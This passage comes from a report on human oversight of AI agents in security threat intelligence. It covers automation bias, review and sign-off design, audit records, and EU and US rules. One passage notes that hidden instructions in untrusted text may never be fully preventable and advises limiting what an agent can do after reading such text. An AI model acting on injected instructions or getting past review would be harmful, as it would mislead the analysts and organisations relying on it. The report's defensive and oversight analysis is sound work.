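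Much of this independence came from local knowledge. The agent labelled 15 alerts uncertain because machines had contacted a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed them as harmless because students at a university often set up such connections. One analyst also caught an invented domain name by asking the agent where the name came from.

In about a quarter of the cases, however, the analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty. They may have been right to, but later readers can't tell that the agent was ever unsure. On a third of the alerts they removed the agent's recommended action, and they never added or strengthened one. If the agent sometimes recommended too little, these reviews didn't correct it. Banstola and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the analysts' vigilance, but nobody independently checked whether the drafts they accepted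 were right, so the study can't show how many errors they missed. The analysts were also experienced, volunteered to use the agent, and chose which alerts to give it.

### Evidence from other fields

In medical experiments, expertise reduced automation bias but did not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

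Other medical results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgment. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice, so the rate was higher when the advice was wrong. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, though this doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

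Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. The newer one, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparisons between different tasks. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. An earlier review of over 100 studies by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found a similar gap of 0.23, mostly with older kinds of AI. In that review, adding AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but adding people made results worse where the AI was better.

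These averages need caution because the studies differ a great deal and AI agents searched for and read the papers in the newer analysis, with only small human audits. They also measure typical performance, while a hospital may want a reviewer mainly to stop the rare mistake that would shut down its laboratory. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that a human reviewer always improves the outcome.

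### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice from an AI and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A good explanation should reduce both errors, whereas one that is merely persuasive makes people accept more advice, whether it is correct or wrong.

The only direct comparison from security is small. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 students sort simulated alerts using four kinds of explanation. Participants were right 65% of the time with a probability display, 71% with a short written argument, 78% when they could see what would change the verdict, and 82% with a probability plus an optional argument. Novices sometimes accepted the written arguments uncritically. Everyone got an explanation, so the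 study doesn't show whether one is better than none. Rajhans works for a security vendor and calls the study's advice preliminary.

A larger experiment tested explanations and sources separately. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a language model that was wrong half the time.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
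|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit for wrong answers. Explanations that contradicted themselves helped people notice mistakes, which is a reason not to let an agent polish its reasoning before an analyst sees it.

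Reviewers may accept fewer wrong answers if they see arguments both for and against each answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people difficult science problems that they couldn't check themselves. By the paper's figures, people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 58% with an argument for the answer, and 47% with arguments for and against it. With only about 100 wrong answers in each group, these differences could be due to chance. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati also claim that one-sided explanations increase "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but in their own table that share is highest among people who saw no explanation.

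Broader evidence on explanations is mixed. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between AI advice with and without explanations. A reanalysis in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out, which may explain the lack of a difference. Newer results are more favourable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points without measurably reducing people's ability to override wrong advice. The newer meta-analysis also links explanations to larger gains, though it can't show that the explanations caused them.

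*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem from scratch. This condition could reconcile many of the earlier findings. An analyst can quickly check the agent's argument when the cited passages appear beside it, but the argument alone gives the analyst a reason to agree and no easy way to test it.

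### Is human review a rubber stamp?

Some practitioners think people can't usefully review agents at all. Steve Tidwell argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* that a human reviewer adds delay and a false sense of security, because an agent processes data far faster than a person can read and analysts tend to assume its reasoning is better than theirs. He says a security strategy has already failed if it depends on somebody noticing a tiny deviation in a 10,000-line log, and that people should instead audit the rules the agent works under. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues similarly that a person can read 10 outputs a day closely but will approve whatever arrives when faced with 100,000.

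Neither article offers data, but Microsoft's experiment partly supports them. Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict from the agent often went along with it, and Bono concludes that analysts may as well not review emails that get this verdict. How much that policy would hurt detection depends on the agent, though. If the agent missed 20% of malicious emails, the analysts and the agent together would find 70% of them, compared with 79% for analysts working without it. This difference could be due to chance.

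The argument is strong against reviewing everything equally, but a team can choose what to review. Tidwell's own proposal requires a supervisor's approval when an agent does something unusual, and Thoughtworks objects to human review only as the sole control. For the hospital's 120 assessments, a selective plan might look like this:

| Type of output | Number a day | Review | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
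| Indicator lookups | 100 | A random 10, at 8 minutes each | 80 minutes |
| Internal assessments | 16 | All, at 10 minutes each | 160 minutes |
| Drafts that name a group to outsiders or propose a block | 4 | All, at 30 minutes each | 120 minutes |

This plan takes 6 hours instead of 16, and the most consequential drafts get far more attention than before. But checking a sample can't be relied on to catch any particular error. If 5 of the 100 lookups each day are wrong, the reviewer has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them that day and a 92% chance over five days. She will probably discover the problem within a week, but by then more than 20 wrong results will have gone through. The plan is acceptable only if a wrong lookup does little damage.

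A team should choose what to review by consequence first and uncertainty second. If people reviewed only the cases that the agent rates as doubtful, they would miss its confident mistakes, since the models tested earlier were badly calibrated. A fixed rule can identify high-consequence drafts, such as those that name a group or request a block. Within each category, the team can then rank drafts by uncertainty, using signs other than the agent's own confidence, such as conflicting reports, a single original source or a failed search.

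### Reviews that can find a mistake

The most promising design is to have the reviewer judge the case before she sees the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The benefit could be large, since people in Microsoft's control group, who never saw the false verdict, missed far fewer threats. But they also flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, compared with 14% for analysts with the agent, so the method creates extra work. The tumour study also shows that people may still abandon a correct first judgment when they see the AI's. The hospital could use this design for its four most consequential drafts and for the sample of lookups. For the draft about Group A, the analyst would see the search results and write down her own suspect and a rough probability. If she and the agent disagreed, a colleague would look at both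 answers.

A review system can also refuse an approval until the reviewer has opened the sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where opening them was optional, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources chose to do so, and may have been more careful to begin with. A reviewer who is required to open a source may close it without reading it.

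Putting the evidence where the reviewer is already looking helps more. The university's analysts barely used their agent until it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. They then kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of cases. A screenshot shows that the agent didn't invent a lookup, but it doesn't show whether the agent ignored a report. The hospital's review screen should therefore also list the search results that the draft doesn't use, with report 4 at the top because it names a different group.

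A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers see the same draft. After seeing a false verdict, 46% of analysts missed a threat. If two reviewers made that mistake independently, both would miss the threat in 21% of cases (0.46 × 0.46). The figure would probably be higher, because the same false verdict would mislead both. A single analyst who hadn't seen the verdict missed the threat in only 17% of cases. These figures come from emails and may not carry over to assessments of attackers, but they suggest that a second reviewer should start from the evidence, without seeing the agent's answer or the first reviewer's.

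The second reviewer could also argue against the draft. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice. That trade-off is reasonable before a public accusation, but not for routine alerts.

The case for written reasons is less direct. Many review systems ask for a reason only when somebody rejects a draft, which makes approving easier than rejecting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The hospital could reverse this by letting an analyst return a draft with one click and asking for a sentence when she approves it. The prompt should be one she can't answer with "Looks good". "What evidence points to this group and not to another?" is better, because an analyst who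 has read only the draft about Group A would struggle to answer it. Reviewers who write the same sentence 16 times a day will start to paste it, so the hospital should keep the question for drafts where the answer matters. It can test these designs by planting mistakes, as *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes.

### Who answers for a mistake after approval?

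Suppose the network team spends a night searching for Group A's tools because of the approved draft, while Group B copies patient records. The analyst who approved the draft is the obvious person to blame. According to Banstola and colleagues, the analyst who closes an alert normally bears the responsibility, whether or not the AI gave her wrong information.

It is fair to hold the analyst responsible only for mistakes she could have found. If report 4 was on her screen and she ignored it, she should answer for that. If the screen showed only the draft, and another 119 were waiting, the head of threat intelligence should answer for a process that made proper review impossible. Otherwise the hospital benefits from the agent's speed while a junior employee carries the risk. Whoever approves a policy answers for what the agent does within it, including results that nobody reviewed. If the hospital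 wrongly blocks a company's server, the company will complain to the hospital, not the analyst, and the hospital may have a claim against the agent's vendor under its contract. The law may add other duties, but the hospital should decide who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong.

The approval record has to contain enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose a senior analyst reviews the rewritten assessment, which calls Group A unlikely:

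| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Draft 2, with its fingerprint |
| Reviewer | Her name and role; she took no part in writing the draft |
| Her judgment before seeing the answer | "Probably not Group A, perhaps 25%" |
| Material available | Reports 1 to 4, the network log and the domain lookup |
| Material opened | Reports 1 and 4, and the network log |
| Time | 5 May, 09:10 to 09:38; three other drafts waiting |
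| Decision | Accepted after one change, with the old and new wording |
| Reason | "Report 4 blames Group B, and report 1 doesn't explain how it identified Group A" |
| Scope | Internal use by the network team; no publication and no blocking |
| Valid until | 12 May, or until one of the reports changes |

Rajhans recommends recording which explanations an analyst viewed before she approved an action. This shows only that she had them open, and if managers rank staff by viewing times, people will learn to leave documents open. The record should also include the length of her queue, which shows whether she had a fair chance to review each action.

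The scope prevents other people from using the approval for purposes the reviewer did not agree to. This reviewer agreed only to internal use, so the press office needs a new sign-off if it wants to name a group publicly. The approval also has an expiry condition. If the security company corrects report 1 on 6 May, the approval lapses, and the hospital has to tell everyone who received the assessment that it is under review again. The reviewer's decision on 5 May was sound, but failing to withdraw the assessment after the correction would be a new mistake, and the record should name the person responsible for withdrawing it.

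## What do laws and official standards require?

Most of what the approval record contains is good practice, not a legal requirement. If the hospital is in the European Union (EU), few binding rules concern the agent itself, because EU law probably doesn't treat it as high-risk. As an operator of an essential service, the hospital must still report serious incidents, and it needs records to do that well. A private company outside the regulated sectors may not have to report them. US intelligence agencies have their own directive on AI.

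### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys an agent is a deployer, while a hospital that builds one for itself is both provider and deployer.

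According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the times of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 doesn't mention saved documents or protection against tampering, so a log could comply without showing what report 4 said.

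Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 19, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, sets the same minimum for providers. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the period. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor alone might control the log, so the hospital should secure access to it in the contract. Keeping the log for a year would be safer than keeping it for only six months.

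The European Commission's *Article 13* page summarises the article as requiring clear instructions and enough transparency for deployers to understand the system's outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions describe the system in general, including its purpose, accuracy and known risks. An analyst could learn from them that the agent often misidentifies groups, but not why it named Group A on 4 May.

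Article 14, on human oversight, is closest to sign-off. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

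Article 26 adds that the people who oversee a system need competence, training, authority and support. An analyst who has four minutes for each assessment and whose manager complains when she rejects one arguably lacks both authority and support. However, Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve a conclusion before it is used. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions. An agent that acts first and lets a person reverse the action could comply if the risks were small enough.

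### Is a threat intelligence agent high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. *Annex III* lists the uses, and the closest one to threat intelligence is critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, this category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals aren't on that list, so the hospital's agent doesn't fall under this category.

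For a water company, the answer depends on what counts as a safety component. Recital 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". A recital explains a law and isn't binding by itself, but the Commission follows this one. For example, the Commission excludes a system that watches an energy grid's communication networks for intrusions and alerts security staff, and notes that it operates independently from the technology that controls the physical grid.

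Other examples are harder to tell apart. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdowns. They say a system that detects such anomalies for a human operator to check isn't high-risk, because it only enriches the operator's decision. The same product could reasonably fit either description. The final guidelines may draw the line more clearly.

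In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the legal definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

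The binding definition covers components whose failure endangers people, which creates a problem for agents that act. Suppose the water company lets its agent cut off the network that controls the pumps whenever it detects a possible attack. A false alarm could stop the water supply. The company could argue that the agent's purpose is still purely cybersecurity, as in the recital. But the argument for treating this agent as high-risk seems stronger, because the Commission excluded the grid monitor for its independence from the physical controls, and this agent can disrupt them.

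The table applies these rules to several possible agents. The classifications are interpretations, and a court or regulator could disagree.

| Use of the agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts assessments of attackers for a hospital or private company | Probably not | Annex III doesn't list this use |
| Warns a water company's security staff about intrusions | Probably not | It serves only cybersecurity and controls nothing physical |
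| Can cut off the network that controls the pumps | Probably | Its failure could endanger people |
| Scores employees as possible insider threats | Probably | Annex III covers monitoring workers' behaviour |
| Helps police to profile suspected attackers | Probably | Annex III covers several uses in law enforcement |
| Is built into a medical device | Depends on the device | It is high-risk if it is a safety component and the device needs an outside assessment |

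Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use if they don't pose a significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, as the European Commission notes in its examples on law enforcement.

A deployer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. If the water company connects its pumps to a product sold for reading threat reports, it may become the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties. The original vendor normally has to help with documents and technical access, but under the amended article it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that customers must not change its product into a high-risk system. The company should check the contract for such a term before connecting the product.

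### When the duties apply

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market or in use before its compliance date is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's language model is a significant change. The new model could make different errors, so a cautious operator would assume that the replacement counts as one.

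Two smaller duties apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. One is in Article 4, which the Omnibus softened. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they needn't guarantee any particular level. For the hospital, this could mean teaching analysts which mistakes the agent tends to make.

The other duty, in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. If the hospital publishes a text by its agent that accuses Group A, sign-off can therefore exempt the hospital from disclosing that AI wrote it, although the Act doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

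### Records behind an incident report

The EU's network security directive, NIS2, applies to many operators of essential services, including larger hospitals, through national laws. It requires them to report significant incidents in stages. Suppose the hospital discovers at 09:00 on 10 May that an attacker has copied patient records, and that this counts as significant:

| Deadline | What the hospital must report |
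|---|---|
| 11 May, 09:00 | An early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act |
| 13 May, 09:00 | A first assessment of severity and impact, with indicators if available |
| One month after the second report | A description of the incident, the likely type of threat or root cause, and the countermeasures |

The hospital doesn't have to name a group in any of these reports, so it can leave out the doubtful claim about Group A. NIS2 doesn't require an audit log of an AI agent either. But if the agent supplied the indicators or the likely cause, the hospital needs to know where they came from, because the authority may ask for evidence. The saved documents and tool results from 4 May would let the hospital answer. Without them, it would have to repeat the investigation while the deadlines were running.

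The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets stricter rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. They must record all IT incidents and all significant cyber threats. A firm must send its first notification of a major incident within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a final report once it has analysed the root cause.

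DORA requires a record of the incident but not of how an agent analysed it, so a bank could meet the duty with a human analyst's notes. Under the AI Act, financial firms must keep an agent's logs with the other records they hold under financial law only if the agent is a high-risk system. A bank whose agent is not high-risk still has a practical reason to keep the agent's log, since a root cause is hard to defend before a supervisor if nobody can trace it to evidence.

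### What ICD 505 requires of US intelligence agencies

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for national security. US intelligence agencies have a binding directive, ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI that they develop, buy or use. It sets several duties that matter for an agent's conclusions:

- People remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace its findings.
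- Agencies must be able to audit their AI for performance and compliance, must do so periodically, and must let their staff verify the results.
- They must keep data traceable from the AI's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".
- Where relevant, the AI must let analysts follow the existing rules on reasoning and sourcing, ICD 203 and ICD 206.
- Recipients must learn when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operations prevent this.

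The last duty would help with copied reports. If another agency's agent received an assessment labelled as AI output, it would have a reason to look for the original sources before counting the assessment as new evidence.

The directive uses the word "auditable" but doesn't specify what a log must contain or how long to keep it. It also requires agencies to track "AI provenance", but it links this to a central register of models. An agency could therefore know exactly which model wrote "Group A is probably responsible" and still not know which report the model relied on. The duty on traceable data and ICD 206 have to fill that gap.

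Most of ICD 505 doesn't apply to AI that is free to the public, if the agency hasn't modified it and uses it on the same terms as the public. An analyst who pastes public threat reports into a free chatbot may therefore have no audit duty under the directive, though a finished assessment still has to follow the sourcing rules. Agencies can also waive minimum risk-management practices if they report the waiver within three days.

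ICD 505 is probably still in force, but its future is uncertain. The Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before a change of government. Her office, ODNI, later made technical amendments to reflect the new president's orders, which suggests the office meant to keep it. In April 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page still listed the directive, with a notice that all such policies were under review. ICD 505 takes its minimum risk-management practices from a presidential memorandum of October 2024, so replacing that memorandum could change what agencies must do even if the directive stays the same.

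### Voluntary guidance

Companies with few binding duties can still use official guidance to write contracts and internal rules. The best known is NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which divides risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It recommends defining and documenting human oversight, and it distinguishes between what happened in a system, how the system reached a decision, and why. This is close to the difference between a log and an explanation. The framework covers every kind of AI, so it doesn't specify which fields a threat intelligence log needs.

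NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI is more specific about sources and recommends reviewing and verifying the citations in a system's output, both before deployment and during use. Many of the research agents in the audits described earlier would have failed this check.

In early 2026, NIST began work specifically on AI agents. It asked the public for information about securing them, announced a standards initiative, and published a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. In it, NIST asks how to record agents' actions so that nobody can alter the record, a problem that hash chains partly solve. These documents collect ideas and don't set requirements, so a vendor's claim to comply with them means very little.

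The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Operators who follow it must log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents. The code recommends that developers make outputs easy for the responsible people to assess, for example through explanations. In December 2025, the NCSC warned that it may never be possible to prevent hidden instructions completely, and advised designers to limit what a system can do after it reads untrusted text. This advice supports letting the gateway refuse the hospital agent's request to block a domain, whatever reason the agent gives.

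### Which feature does each instrument cover?

In the table, "omits" means that the instrument has no specific rule about that feature for an agent's conclusions. An organisation may still need the feature to meet another duty.

| Instrument | Status | Traceable sources | Audit log | Explanation | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Omits | Requires | Requires information for interpreting outputs, but no argument for each conclusion | Requires the power to override, but generally no prior approval |
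| AI Act, other systems | Binding | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits, but review can remove the duty to label published text |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | Omits | Omits | Requires the incident's likely cause, not the agent's reasoning | Omits |
| DORA | Binding on financial firms | Omits | Requires records of incidents, not of the agent | Requires the root cause of major incidents, not the agent's reasoning | Omits |
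| ICD 505 | Binding on US intelligence agencies | Requires traceable data as far as practicable | Requires auditable AI, but no particular log | Requires support for ICD 203 where relevant | Requires the power to reject, but no prior approval |
| NIST framework and 2024 supplement | Voluntary | Recommends checking citations | Recommends monitoring and documentation | Recommends | Recommends defined human oversight |
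| NIST's early 2026 documents on agents | Consultation | Sets no rule | Asks how to do it | Sets no rule | Sets no rule |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Omits | Recommends | Recommends outputs that people can assess | Recommends human oversight |

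## How can a practitioner test whether these features work?

Most of these instruments leave the organisation to find out whether a feature works. A vendor could meet much of the voluntary guidance with a link beside each paragraph, a folder of log files and a button marked "approve". The hospital had all three on 4 May and still approved a wrong conclusion about Group A.

A feature does real work if it meets three conditions:

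- It changes when the facts beneath it change. A confidence score that stays at 90% after the agent loses its only good source isn't measuring the evidence.
- It lets an outsider find an error. An outsider is someone who didn't build the agent, didn't work on the case and can't ask anyone who did.
- Someone must act on what it shows. A named person has to respond, or the software has to hold the draft back until she does.

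The hospital's log met only some of these. It recorded that the agent never opened report 4, so an outsider could have found the omission, but no one was required to check the log.

The table applies the conditions to claims that often appear in sales material.

| Claim | Changes with the facts | Lets an outsider find an error | Someone must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Full reasoning trace" | If the reasoning differs once report 1 is gone | If it is the full text, with the documents beside it | If a stated doubt sends the draft to a reviewer |
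| "Confidence score" | If it drops without report 1 but not without a copy of it | If the vendor explains its basis and shows how past scores compared with the truth | If a low score stops the draft |
| "Human in the loop" | If reviewers reject more drafts when the drafts get worse | If the record shows what the reviewer saw and opened | If nothing goes out without her decision |
| "Immutable audit log" | If every new action produces an entry | If it includes the documents and unused search results | If unusual entries alert a person on duty |

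A single number can hide the evidence against a conclusion. Rajhans therefore recommends showing counter-evidence next to a score. For example, a score showing that an attack is likely would appear with a note that the attacker hasn't yet moved to other machines. Rajhans says the goal is appropriate trust rather than simply more trust.

### How security teams judge these features now

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* is based on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Many wanted to see an AI system's reasoning and sources so that they could check its answers. One warned that citations aren't always reliable, and another had seen models give sound reasoning for wrong answers. A few admitted that they don't always check. A security manager said that people skip one review because the tool has worked well, then skip more, until the model is making decisions without anyone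 noticing. People tend to overstate their diligence in interviews, so skipped checks may be more common than they reported.

Aaron Roberts told Help Net Security that he could follow a chatbot's reasoning and output but often couldn't see why it had changed something. In finance, this kind of gap can prevent a firm from using a tool. For *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026) interviewed six people at banks and consultancies and collected 14 survey responses. One security officer said that auditors won't accept a conclusion if the team can't explain how the system reached it. That demand is reasonable, but an auditor who only reads the explanation could still accept a fluent argument for blaming the wrong group.

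*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners in five organisations who produce and share threat intelligence. Fourteen lacked confidence that AI would carry out sharing tasks correctly, and 13 expected it to introduce inaccuracies. The paper's tests partly support these doubts. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 found only a fraction of the indicators in the evidence and struggled to tie every claim to that evidence.

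Vendors' surveys are larger, but the companies that run them sell the products in question. In Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report*, a survey of 450 security leaders, 46% said that seeing how AI reaches its conclusions would do most to raise their confidence. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* reports that 89% of security professionals already have good visibility into AI's reasoning, yet 74% are limiting its autonomy until explainability improves. This may be because they can read the reasoning but can't check it. Darktrace's summary doesn't give the number of respondents.

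More explanation doesn't necessarily help. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites earlier work in which a security team received a tool that explained its outputs. Analysts made little use of the tool, and it didn't improve their accuracy.

Fewer teams test their systems against known answers. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for the vendor Prophet Security:

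| How the team checks AI verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| A person reviews every verdict | 57% |
| Senior analysts check a sample | 40% |
| The team compares verdicts with labelled data or staged attacks | 32% |
| The team relies on the vendor's accuracy figures | 19% |
| No formal process | 5% |

Respondents could give several answers. Only 40% of them run AI in their security operations, so if only those people answered this question, the figures describe about 100 respondents.

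When analysts review every AI verdict, many of the reviews are probably quick. The median organisation in Prophet's survey receives about 100 alerts a day, or 700 a week. Analysts in Torq's survey spend an average of 8.6 hours a week overseeing AI, which is enough for about 64 reviews at 8 minutes each. At that rate, reviewing 700 verdicts would take about 11 analysts, and 35% of the teams in Prophet's survey have fewer than ten. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys and assumes that AI handles every alert.

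SANS also surveys the field with vendor funding. Its 2026 AI survey had 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft, and covered 536 practitioners and 57 senior leaders. According to SANS Institute (2026), 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects and responds to threats, and more than half said they had no formal audit framework. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* adds that AI guidance had misled two thirds of practitioners at least once in the past year. SANS warns that a team that tracks only time saved may not notice missed threats, and recommends measuring precision and recall.

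SANS also ran a threat intelligence survey of 401 professionals, which had seven sponsors. SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of organisations use AI in this work, mostly to summarise data and write reports, and that the human-in-the-loop model is "holding firm". This is evidence that people still take part, but not that they catch mistakes. Many teams may not even have a set point at which to check the AI's work. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

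### Scoring how quickly analysts understand

*AI Explainability Standards*, an online guide for security teams, proposes two measures. "Explainability time" is how long an analyst takes to understand why an agent made a decision. The "explainability score" is a single rating from 1 to 5 for the clarity, accuracy and completeness of the explanation. The guide provides templates with fields for the decision, the main evidence, the rules applied and the next steps. It doesn't set a pass mark or report any test of whether conclusions are more often correct when scores are high.

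The time an analyst needs to find out whether an explanation is wrong would be a better measure than how quickly she understands it or how highly she rates it. She could understand "Three separate reports name Group A" in five seconds and rate it 5 even if it is wrong, because she would see the error only when she opened the reports. A team could give her ten explanations, five of them flawed, and record how long she takes and how many she judges correctly.

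The guide is still useful as a checklist, especially its instruction that agents note conflicting data and assumptions. But its sample confidence entry, "High (90%)", mixes confidence with likelihood. A team that adopts the templates should split the confidence field into separate fields for confidence and likelihood.

### What Microsoft and Torq advertise and document

Microsoft advertises "transparent reasoning and clear verdicts" from the agent that sorts its customers' security alerts. A clear verdict can still be wrong, so a buyer needs to know which records it is based on.

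Microsoft's guides to Security Copilot, the product that includes these agents, describe an audit log and a way to export administrators' activity. A buyer should export the log of one run and check whether it contains the documents the agent read, because a record of who changed a setting wouldn't explain why the agent reached a conclusion about Group A.

The setup instructions for another agent, which analyses security data, mention an evidence trail and a justification. Microsoft ties this agent to the identity of the user who configures it. That limits the agent to one user's instance, but it also raises the problem GNAT's developers had, when nobody could tell an agent's changes from an analyst's. To check for this, the buyer can perform one action by hand, have the agent perform the same action, and see whether the log shows which was which.

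Microsoft describes how to create a read-only role for the Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent, a sensible limit on what the agent can change. It also states that owners and contributors can see the finished report. Seeing a report doesn't mean approving it, so the hospital would have to add its own approval step before a briefing reaches an executive.

Torq makes stronger claims in *AI Security and Trust*, a marketing page that promises a timeline of the reasoning behind every action and "immutable audit logs" that record every decision and that nobody can edit. The page doesn't explain what prevents editing, whether Torq's own administrators could do it, or who else holds a fingerprint of the log. It also doesn't mention search results that the agent ignored. Torq says customers can require human confirmation for some responses and let the system carry out others alone. "Human in the loop"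 is therefore a setting, and a buyer has to test the product with the settings it will use.

Torq also quotes a customer whose agents handle all of its first-level alerts, but that figure doesn't measure how many alerts they handle correctly.

### A trial in six steps

The hospital can run the trial below during a pilot of about four weeks, using its own cases and the version it intends to buy. The pass marks are suggestions, and a team whose agent can block systems should set them higher.

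1. **Trace random claims to their original sources.** The tester picks one claim from each of 60 drafts, opens the cited passage and follows it back to whoever first published the information. The hospital passes the agent if the passages fully support at least 57 of the 60 claims and none of the failures could lead to a block or a public accusation. A score of 57 would put the true rate between about 86% and 98%.

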